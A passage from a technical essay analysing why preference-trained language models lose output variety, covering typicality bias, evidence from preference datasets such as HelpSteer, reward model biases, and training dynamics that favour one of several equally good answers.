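| Joke B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Joke C | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Joke D | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Joke E | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| Five requests, one joke | 0.4% | 1% | 11% | 44% |

Joke A is at first only 1.2 times as likely as joke B, but at γ = 10 it is 6 times as likely. The model goes from telling joke E once in ten requests to about once in 70,000, though joke E is exactly as good as joke A. As γ grows without limit, the model tells joke A every time. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a tiebreaker.

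Sharpening keeps the jokes in their original order for any exponent above zero, and it changes their probabilities only if those probabilities start out unequal. If the base model had given each joke a probability of 0.20, they would all have stayed at 0.20 whatever the value of γ. With an unbiased reward (α = 0), tied jokes keep their base proportions, so a good joke that was rare stays rare. Typicality bias is not the only possible cause of narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes a similar collapse to the training objective itself.

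### When one answer is better

Now suppose joke E is better than joke A. Its utility advantage, Δ, multiplies its odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. Its lower typicality divides them by $k^{\gamma}$, where *k* is the ratio of joke A's base probability to joke E's, here 3. Joke E becomes the likelier one only if the gain exceeds the loss. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the condition

$$\Delta>(\alpha+\beta)\log k$$

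With α and β both at 0.1, joke E needs an advantage of more than 0.22. Raters who judged only quality would prefer a joke with that advantage 55% of the time. A joke a thousand times less likely than joke A would need an advantage of 1.4, and the same raters would prefer it 80% of the time.

The threshold is the sum of two parts. The first, α log *k*, is the bonus that biased raters give the more typical joke, so a better joke's advantage must exceed it before they prefer that joke on balance. The second, β log *k*, comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, and would exist even if the raters had no bias. If a better joke's advantage lies between α log *k* and the full threshold, biased raters prefer it more often than not, but the trained model still produces the more typical joke more often.

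Whether a large γ makes typicality override quality depends on why γ is large. If the bias is strong, the threshold is high too. In the limit of strong bias, as Wang and colleagues note, the model produces the starting model's most likely text, however poor it is. If γ is large because β is small, the threshold falls towards α log *k*. A model trained with a weak penalty can therefore reliably pick the better joke when there is one, but collapse severely when the jokes are equally good.

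Arithmetic differs from jokes because one answer is right. Suppose the base model is twice as likely to give a common wrong answer as the right one, and the right answer has a utility advantage of 1. With α and β at 0.1, typicality alone would make the wrong answer 4 times as likely as the right one, but the utility advantage multiplies the right answer's odds by about 22,000. The trained model therefore gives about 5,500 right answers for each wrong one. The same training that removes variety from jokes makes the model more reliable here. Rafailov and colleagues give another case where concentration is desirable, a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers.

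Sharpening can improve reasoning even when it uses no information about correctness. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled solutions from base models with the probability of each whole text raised to a power above 1, without further training or a reward. This did nearly as well as reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, presumably because correct solutions tend to be among the likelier ones. Sharpening offers no comparable benefit for equally good jokes, since the likeliest joke is no better than the others.

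Karan and Du also report that repeated attempts with their method kept more variety than those of models trained by reinforcement learning. They measured variety by how often at least one of several attempts solved the problem, which doesn't show whether a model would tell different jokes. Still, the result suggests that a modest exponent need not cause the kind of collapse that reinforcement learning does.

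### Exact texts and ideas

The exponent applies to the probability of an exact text, so each wording of the same joke counts separately.

Suppose a base model has two equally good ideas for a coffee joke. One is a wry observation about mornings that can be worded in 100 ways, each with a probability of 0.005, for a total of 0.50. The other is a pun that works in only one wording, with a probability of 0.10. The observation is therefore five times as likely as the pun. At γ = 2, the weight of each wording is its probability squared, so the observation has a total weight of 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, while the pun has a weight of 0.10² = 0.01. The pun is now four times as likely as the observation.

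In general, sharpening gives an idea with total probability *P*, spread evenly over *n* wordings, a weight of $P^{\gamma}/n^{\gamma-1}$. An idea therefore loses more weight the more ways there are to say it. This favours set phrases and stock jokes, which people repeat almost word for word, over thoughts that everyone would word differently. Sharpening can reverse the order of ideas, though tied texts stay tied.

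All this assumes that raters respond to familiar wording. If they respond to familiar ideas instead, regardless of wording, the bonus in the reward depends on each idea's total probability. Each idea then gets a weight of $P^{\gamma}$. At γ = 2, the odds are 25 to 1 in favour of the observation, so the model still collapses, but onto the opposite joke.

The outputs that Zhang and colleagues print include both kinds of repetition. Five requests for a joke about cars returned the same joke word for word, about a car that got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. Five requests for a joke about drinking returned the joke about scientists who don't trust atoms in five different wordings. Strong sharpening of exact texts would produce the car jokes. It is harder to explain the drinking jokes that way, because an exponent large enough to eliminate every other joke about drinking should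 also have made one wording dominate, unless the wordings were about equally likely. The drinking jokes look more like a collapse onto an idea. However, these samples are hand-picked, and five jokes are too few to show which explanation is right.

The distinction between texts and ideas also explains why sharpening isn't the same as lowering the temperature. Zhang and colleagues say that sharpening behaves like temperature scaling, which is true if the temperature applies to whole completions, but in practice programs apply it to one token at a time. Karan and Du, who call the confusion a common misconception, give an example in which one opening token leads to a single text with a probability of 0.40, and another leads to two texts with 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter.) Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours the first token, by 0.16 to 0.125. Squaring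 the probabilities of the opening tokens favours the second, by 0.25 to 0.16, because a token's probability includes everything that might follow it.

As a result, a user can't undo the sharpening by raising the temperature to match. In the coffee example, the sharpened model favours the pun by 4 to 1. If the first token decides between the pun and the observation, sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, which leaves the pun ahead by 2 to 1, whereas the base model favoured the observation by 5 to 1.

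### What the argument assumes

Typicality can decide between completions only if they are about equally good, though Zhang and colleagues note that they need not be exactly tied. How close they must be depends on the utility difference needed to override typicality. For jokes A and E, that threshold is 0.22, so typicality still decides if the difference is well below that. Jokes A and B are almost equally typical, so their threshold is only 0.04, and joke B would overtake joke A if raters who judged only quality preferred it even 51% of the time. Training magnifies any small, consistent difference in reward, and typicality is only one possible source of such a difference. A model that collapsed onto one joke because it was very slightly better would look much the same, so the theory depends on whether the discarded answers really were as good.

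The formula also describes the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. The developers of Olmo 3 used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning stage. With β at zero, the theoretical optimum puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, and how close a model gets depends on how long its developers train it. Before the model reaches the optimum, γ is a poor predictor of how varied its outputs will be.

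In addition, preference training usually starts from the SFT model, while the typicality term uses the base model. With two different models, the powers no longer combine into a single γ. The optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If SFT had made the five jokes equally likely, preference training with α = β would only return them to their base proportions, which range from 0.30 to 0.10. A model that SFT had already narrowed to one or two jokes could end up severely collapsed even with almost no typicality bias.

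The assumption that base-model probability measures typicality causes a more technical difficulty. A text's probability shrinks as the text gets longer, so a long answer counts as less typical than a short one even if every phrase in it is a cliché. When Zhang and colleagues estimated α from human ratings, at about 0.6, they avoided this by using the average log-probability per token. But the derivation uses the total. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for tied texts of *L* tokens each is

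$$\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta L}$$

With an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, the original formula gives an exponent of 7, which raises joke A's probability from 0.30 to 0.74. If the jokes are 20 tokens long and the bias works on the average, the exponent is 1.3, and joke A rises only to 0.33. Exact texts can differ in probability by far more than these five jokes do, so even a small exponent may matter. An exponent of 1.3 turns a lead of 1,000 to 1 under the base model into one of about 8,000 to 1.

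## Do human raters and preference data favour typical text?

On average, they do. In five preference datasets, the preferred answers tended to have a higher probability under a base model. It is less clear that familiarity caused the preference, since predictable text is often also clearer and more coherent. None of the tests focused on jokes or stories, where the theory matters most.

### Why familiar text might appeal to raters

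Robert Zajonc's 1968 experiments showed that the more often people saw nonsense words and unfamiliar symbols, the more they liked them. He called this the mere-exposure effect. Zhang and colleagues cite it along with research by Reber, Alter, Oppenheimer and others on processing fluency, which suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. They also cite schema congruity theory, according to which people accept information less critically when it fits their expectations.

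Not all schema research predicts that people prefer the typical. Mandler's theory predicts that people will like things that depart moderately from their expectations, and Meyers-Levy and Tybout, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, found in 1989 that people rated moderately unusual products above both typical and very unusual ones. A good punchline also departs moderately from expectations. The psychology makes a typicality bias plausible, but only data from raters can show whether it exists and how large it is.

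### The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in Nvidia's *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). An Nvidia model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and some 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each response independently rather than choosing between two.

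Zhang and colleagues made the comparisons themselves. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and recorded which of the two had the higher helpfulness rating. They then computed each response's average log-probability per token under a base model, $\bar\ell$, and fitted

$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ more helpful than }j)}{P(j\text{ more helpful than }i)}=\alpha\,(\bar\ell_i-\bar\ell_j)$$

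If typicality made no difference, α would be close to zero. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second base model. They also repeated it with a larger set that included pairs with unequal correctness ratings, and adjusted for the difference in correctness.

| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
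| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that a response one standard deviation more typical than its partner gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. An effect this large in so many pairs is very unlikely to be due to chance.

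In the larger set, α is smaller but the odds ratio is higher. The figures imply that its pairs vary about twice as much in typicality, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per token instead of 0.6. Pairs that differ in correctness therefore seem to differ more in typicality, which suggests that typicality and quality are hard to separate.

### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The theory is about equally good answers, but the regression compares answers that annotators rated as unequally helpful. Matching the answers on correctness rules out only one reason for the difference in helpfulness. The annotation guidelines define a correct response as factual and covering everything the prompt asked for. Zhang and colleagues don't control for coherence, which includes clarity, contradictions and repetition, and has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness.

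This omission matters because Wang, Dong and colleagues measure coherence by a base model's perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. Zhang and colleagues use the same average log-probability to measure typicality. Perplexity is a reasonable measure of coherence, since Wang, Dong and colleagues could use Llama 2 13B's perplexity to tell texts from shuffled copies at least 98.5% of the time in two collections. When annotators rightly mark down a muddled answer, this therefore shows up as typicality bias in the regression.

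HelpSteer includes coherence ratings, so anyone could add them to the regression. An α that stayed positive would be more convincing, though the ratings may be too noisy to remove the problem entirely. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the successor dataset, reports annotator agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even after the developers clarified the guidelines and removed the most disputed responses, agreement was 0.43 for coherence, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness.

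Length could also inflate α. The opening of a text is the hardest part to predict, so short texts tend to have a lower average log-probability per token. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely unpredictable. They reduced this problem by scoring each story with its prompt in front. In HelpSteer, more verbose responses also tend to get slightly higher helpfulness ratings (a correlation of 0.26), so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for longer answers.

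Even without these problems, HelpSteer would be weak evidence about jokes. Five of its eight task types are rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text. The developers deliberately included many prompts of these types, and the average prompt in the dataset is about 2,500 characters long. An unexpected answer to such a prompt is often wrong, but a joke has to be somewhat unexpected to be funny.

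General-purpose ratings may not reward humour. Wang, Dong and colleagues also analysed Open Assistant, an earlier dataset in which volunteers rated answers for quality, creativity and humour. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour. This mostly reflects what people ask assistants for, but developers train models on mixtures of this kind, and people also use those models to write jokes.

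### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They used five base models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. If typicality made no difference, this would happen in 50% of pairs.

| Dataset | Who made the judgements | Preferred answer was likelier |
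|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

All 20 shares are above 50%. With 2,500 pairs, though, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lowest share could be above 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the excess as 4 to 12 points, but the smallest excess in their chart is 1.6 points. They had no separate correctness ratings for most of these datasets and did not adjust for quality. If better answers are on average more predictable, the shares would exceed 50% even if the raters were unbiased.

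GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, so they aren't evidence about human psychology. Model judges may be more biased towards typical text than people are. Nik Khah and Bahreini report that a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues found model judges give predictable text higher scores than human raters do. The lowest shares in the table come from human judgements of summaries, but the range for HelpSteer2, which people also rated, is close to UltraFeedback's. These data therefore don't show whether models are more biased.

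Raters' stated reasons are also weak evidence about whether they favour typical text. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators explained their choices in writing, and a language model sorted the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness. But the guidelines had told annotators to focus on substance, and people are often unaware that familiarity influences them.

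### What the estimates imply for a joke

The α estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula for the sharpening exponent γ, because the estimate is per token and the formula applies to whole texts. Zhang and colleagues use the symbol α for both and don't convert between them. For a joke of 50 tokens, dividing 0.57 by 50 gives a whole-text α of about 0.011. With a KL weight β of 0.1, γ is only 1.11, and even with β at 0.01 it would be about 2.1.

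The bias still matters, because whole texts can differ enormously in probability. A standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs is about 0.62 in log-probability per token. If two 50-token jokes differ by this much per token, the total difference is 31, so one joke is more than ten trillion times as likely as the other. Raters with an α of 0.57 would give the more typical joke a bonus of 0.57 × 0.62 = 0.35. With β at 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e^3.5, or about 33.

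Suppose a base model tells stock jokes half the time and original jokes the other half. Each original joke is far less likely than a stock joke, but there are far more original ones. If the stock jokes are one standard deviation more typical per token, training would favour them by 33 to 1, and they would make up 97% of the jokes the model tells.

Training would, however, barely favour one stock joke over another. If two stock jokes of 50 tokens differ by a factor of 1.2 in total probability, their average log probabilities per token differ by less than 0.004, which raters would hardly notice. So the estimate predicts a small repertoire of stock jokes told in roughly their original proportions, more like the 25 jokes ChatGPT tells most often than the same joke five times out of five. All of this assumes that ratings of summaries and factual answers carry over to jokes, which no one has shown.

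### Tests on stories

A clean test on creative writing would need stories that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create such pairs with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They got less predictable stories by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 or by choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories, but not by asking for a story with a probability under 10%.

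But several of the less predictable stories were worse. In one, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, but the river later turns out to have been erased from the map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story in each was more predictable. On a five-point scale for coherence, they gave 2 or less to three of the eight less predictable stories and one of the eight more predictable ones. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. The sample is tiny, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme. Still, it shows how a preference for coherent stories could be mistaken for a preference for typical ones.

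In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini used language models as judges. They took two open model families of the same size, Zephyr and OLMo-2, and had the model from each stage of training compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. They recorded the probability each model gave to each story being the better one. If preference training makes models prefer predictable writing, models from later stages should favour the more predictable story more strongly than the base model does.

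DPO training barely increased the models' preference for predictable stories. For each unit of difference in log-probability per token, the OLMo-2 base model was 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, and the DPO-trained version was 6.4 points more likely. Zephyr leaned slightly towards the less predictable story, and more so after DPO, though its results were compatible with no preference. The HelpSteer estimate would correspond to a shift of about 14 points near even odds. The sample was too small to rule out an increase after DPO of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

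The same training did make the models' own stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their base model's, and Zephyr's were about 24% less surprising. So models can write more predictably without a matching change in which stories they pick. This is only indirect evidence against the theory, because DPO directly changes the probabilities of a model's own answers and need not change its choices when it is asked to judge stories. The pairs also mixed stories from different stages of training, which made it hard to separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for stories by more fully trained models.

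### Elias and the lighthouse

Another way to look for a cause is to search the training data for a particular habit. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They gave each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each.

88.3% of the stories contain at least one of the same 11 words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the last is "lighthouse", which appears in 51.2% of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

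Hamilton and Mimno compared the words' frequencies with those in 2,700 English-language books published between 2007 and 2021 and in OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published fiction | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
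| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

The name Elias appears about 900 times as often in models' writing as in published books. The names are much more common in post-training stories than in pretraining fiction. The share of stories with any of the 11 words rises through post-training, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% among the preferred answers for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This rise supports preference data as a cause, and a model could hardly have picked up the habit from published fiction.

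The support is limited, though. The SFT data is so much larger that it still contains most of the stories with these words, 2,092 compared with 548 in the DPO data. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair. DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers, so if the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't train a model to favour lighthouses. Counting the rejected stories that contain these words would be a simple check.

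Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues define it, fits these results poorly. Sharpening favours whatever is already likely under the base model. If the base model chose names about as often as they appear in its training text, it would choose Elias less often than more common names, and sharpening would make Elias rarer still. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain why these stories dominate. They suggest that alignment may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, but leave this for future work. A story about a keeper alone in a lighthouse avoids both. If they are right, raters or the developers' rules would favour it because it is harmless, whether or not it is typical.

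One way the theory could still hold is that a rare kind of story can be the most likely kind if all the others are rarer. Suppose that after SFT a model writes lighthouse stories 3% of the time and 97 other kinds 1% of the time each. If sharpening acts on kinds of story, an exponent of 5 raises the share of lighthouse stories to 71%. But typicality would then have to mean what is likely under the SFT model, which is very different from what feels familiar to a human rater. It's also unclear whether lighthouse stories were ever the most likely kind. Fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons is among the main topics of OLMo 3's post-training stories, though much of it may answer requests for fan fiction.

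The other is that a word's overall frequency isn't its probability in answer to a particular prompt. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports one-word answers from 105 models. In many categories the models chose the obvious example, such as Sahara (99% of the answers in its category) or hammer (95%). But when they could give any English word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The word is uncommon, but people often name it as a favourite, so it could be a likely answer to that request. Elias might likewise be a likely name for the hero when the request for a story is three words long. Word counts can't settle this, because the theory depends on the base model's probability for a story given the prompt, which Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure.

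### Biases in reward models

A reward model can pick up biases of its own, so it might favour typical text even if the raters don't. To test for such biases, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while changing as little else as possible. They showed 100 pairs for each feature to people and to seven models, four of which were reward models trained on the Skywork data.

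Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models matched people's choices fairly closely on lists but disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

The training data leaned only slightly towards some of these features. When only one of two answers used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Reward models can therefore turn a weak pattern in the data into a strong preference before reinforcement learning begins. Vague statements are probably predictable too, so a bias towards vagueness could contribute to typicality bias, though a bias towards jargon might work against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test whether any of the five biases makes a model's answers less varied.

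*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct link to typicality. It used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then repeated this for the best and the worst thing ever. More frequent words got higher scores from eight models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst".

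Positive words are more frequent in English, which could explain part of the bias towards frequent words. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word is, the bias remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". So some reward models have this bias, but far from all do. One model's highest-scoring answers included "sonder", a word that a writer invented in 2012.

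Christian and colleagues compare the pattern to the mere-exposure effect in people, but suggest that it comes from the base model. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a pretrained language model, so it starts out with that model's probabilities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, and traces the differences to the log-probabilities of the underlying pretrained models. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. These differences concern values rather than a preference for typical text, but they show that a base model's probabilities can influence the reward independently of human raters.

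## Would models collapse even if the data had no such bias?

Models can collapse even without this bias. In several small experiments, a program rather than human raters checked the answers, yet the trained models still converged on one of several equally correct answers. Typicality bias in human judgements can't explain those cases. Some other explanations concern the distribution that training aims for, and others concern how the model moves toward it during training.

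### Exact ties keep their proportions

If the raters have no bias and the reward model gives several jokes exactly the same score, the optimum keeps those jokes in their starting proportions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that this holds for any value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed it in a simulation with 100 possible answers, where one of two equally rewarded answers was 15 times as likely as the other both before and after training.

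Training still changes the output by removing bad answers. If good jokes make up half of what the starting model writes, each good joke becomes about twice as likely. A reader would see fewer bad jokes but the same mix of good ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, and a model that starts out strongly favouring one answer continues to favour it. But the good jokes are as varied as they were before, so ties alone don't cause mode collapse.

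### Small differences in reward

Reward models rarely give exact ties, because a score can be any number. If one joke scores 0.3 more than another and β is 0.1, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e³, or about 20. Raters whose preferences matched those scores would pick the higher-scoring joke only 57% of the time.

The gap can come from error alone, because a reward model learns from a limited number of judgements and will score some jokes slightly too high and others slightly too low. Unlike typicality bias, these errors can favour any joke. Joke E, for example, is the least typical of the five coffee jokes in the earlier example. If the reward model scores it 0.3 too high, training with β at 0.1 raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.69.

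Having more good answers doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model starts with many equally good, equally likely answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. At the optimum, two random answers match about $e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}$ times as often as before. That is 2.7 times as often when σ equals β, and 55 times when σ is twice β. GX-Chen and colleagues don't estimate how large such errors are in real reward models, so it is hard to say how much collapse they cause.

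Even with a KL penalty, training can leave some answers with far too little probability to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a penalty weight β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if the starting model gave both the same probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof shows only that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the starting model does.

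GX-Chen and colleagues also tested when a better but less typical answer becomes the more likely one. In their simulation, one answer had a reward of 1.0 and another had 0.75, but the worse answer started out nearly seven times as likely. The formula predicts that the better answer overtakes it once β falls below 0.13. In the simulation, this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

The effect was much milder in their test on open-ended requests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on prompts from real conversations, using a reward model to score its answers. With both of the standard algorithms they tried, semantic diversity on a separate set of prompts fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer stayed at 4.0 with one algorithm and fell to 3.9 with the other, while variety in wording rose. The chat model may have lost much of its variety before this experiment,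 and training may have stopped well short of the optimum. Even so, the result is a reason not to read the formula's enormous ratios as predictions about real models.

### One reward for people who disagree

Reward gaps can also come from differences in taste. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a wry observation and the other 40% always prefer a pun. The observation wins 60% of the comparisons, so a standard reward model, which gives each joke a single score, fits a gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked the observation 60% of the time, so the scores can't show whether the raters disagree with each other.

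If the two jokes start equally likely and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of the observation over the pun to 58 to 1. The model then tells the pun less than 2% of the time, although 40% of people prefer it. With β at 0.01, even a 51–49 split among raters would produce odds of 55 to 1.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes a bias in standard RLHF to the KL penalty and calls the extreme case preference collapse. The formula for the optimum shows how the penalty can distort preferences even when it is strong. If raters prefer the observation to the pun 60–40 and β is 1, training multiplies the observation's starting odds by 1.5, so the model matches the raters' split only if it started at 50–50. A model that started out telling the pun nine times as often as the observation would still tell the pun 86% of the time.

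GX-Chen and colleagues also give the optimum for training that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. This optimum doesn't depend on the model's starting probabilities. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, which reproduces the 60–40 split exactly. With a weight of 0.1, the model would again favour the observation by 58 to 1, so an entropy bonus doesn't guarantee much variety.

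### How an early lead grows

A model can collapse even when its reward contains no noise or disagreement, as happened when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model gave it in the right format, and anything else earned 0. The optimum would have kept the two numbers in their starting proportions. But with β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, but not all did. Settling on 2 is especially hard to reconcile with the optimum, where 1 is more likely than 2 whatever the value of β.

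Sampling could explain the collapse. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. The training program draws eight answers and gets three As, one B and four wrong ones. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer is 0.5 above average. Training pushes A up three times and B once. A is now more likely to come up in the next batch, so training will probably push it up more often than B again.

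Larger batches reduce the role of luck, but A still gets three pushes for every two that B gets. The ratio of their probabilities tends to grow past 3 to 2, because each push adds to an answer's logit, a score whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. Adding to the logit multiplies the probability, and A's probability is multiplied more often than B's. Luck still matters early on, since a few batches with more Bs than As could put B ahead.

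*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, gives an equation for the average effect:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A\,a_A-p_B\,a_B$$

Here $p$ is an answer's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward. The proof assumes that each answer has its own logit and that training takes very small steps. When A and B are both correct, their advantages are equal, so the more likely one gains on the other as long as the model still gives some wrong answers. Solving the equation for the example gives these results:

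| Wrong answers | Answer A | Answer B | As for every B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 13 |

The lead grows more slowly as the wrong answers disappear. If every answer were correct, both advantages would be zero and the lead would stop growing.

Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable and that their equation still applies with a KL penalty, but their proof has no KL term. With the penalty included, an answer that has gained probability over an equally good one gets a larger penalty, and training that reached the optimum would restore the starting proportions. In practice the penalty may be too weak to do this. With β at 0.001, if the ratio of A's probability to B's triples, A's penalty exceeds B's by 0.001 × log 3, or about 0.001. That is small compared with the advantage of 0.5 that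 the correct answers had in the batch of eight.

The lead grows because of the way training updates the model, not because of expected return itself, which is the same for every mixture of A and B. If each update raised an answer's logit by its advantage alone, without multiplying by its probability, A and B would stay at 3 to 2. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also suggests the update rule as a cause, and describes an alternative that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

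Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a grid with two destinations that earn the same reward. There are 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. The agent found both early in training, but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly every time, despite a bonus for entropy. By analogy, training might favor an idea that a model can word in many ways over a pun that works in only one.

They also trained Gemma-3 4B on three kinds of puzzle with several valid solutions each. After standard training with a KL penalty, repeated samples covered between 10% and 32% of the valid solutions, depending on the puzzle. Dividing each reward by how often the answer occurs raised this to between 44% and 90%. The weight that training gives to frequent answers clearly affects coverage here. But the paper gives no coverage figures for the model before training, so the results don't show how much variety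 the standard method removed.

### Rewards that are only right or wrong

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. Without a KL penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives many. Even a tiny penalty breaks this tie in favour of variety. Among models that are always right, it favours the one closest to the base model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that the optimum approaches it as β, the weight of the penalty, approaches zero. In theory, then, a small β doesn't lead to collapse when answers are exactly tied.

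Dymetman argues that models collapse anyway because they often cannot match the filtered model but can easily learn to repeat one correct answer. When β is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs any loss of variety.

His example uses sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The model he trained can see only the second digit when it chooses the third. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have put about half its probability on the other six correct sequences.

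The model's limited view doesn't explain the final collapse onto 000. The model could also have been right every time by starting and ending with 0 and varying the middle digit. That would have scored slightly higher because it would have kept the model closer to the base model, but training didn't find this solution.

Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that received all the earlier digits as input and could match the filtered model exactly. The model still collapsed when training started from the base model with a small β. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β reduced the problem. These calculations used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the collapse. A likely reason is that updates to an answer's logit are multiplied by the answer's own probability. If an answer nearly disappears while the model is learning to avoid mistakes, the penalty can bring it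 back only very slowly.

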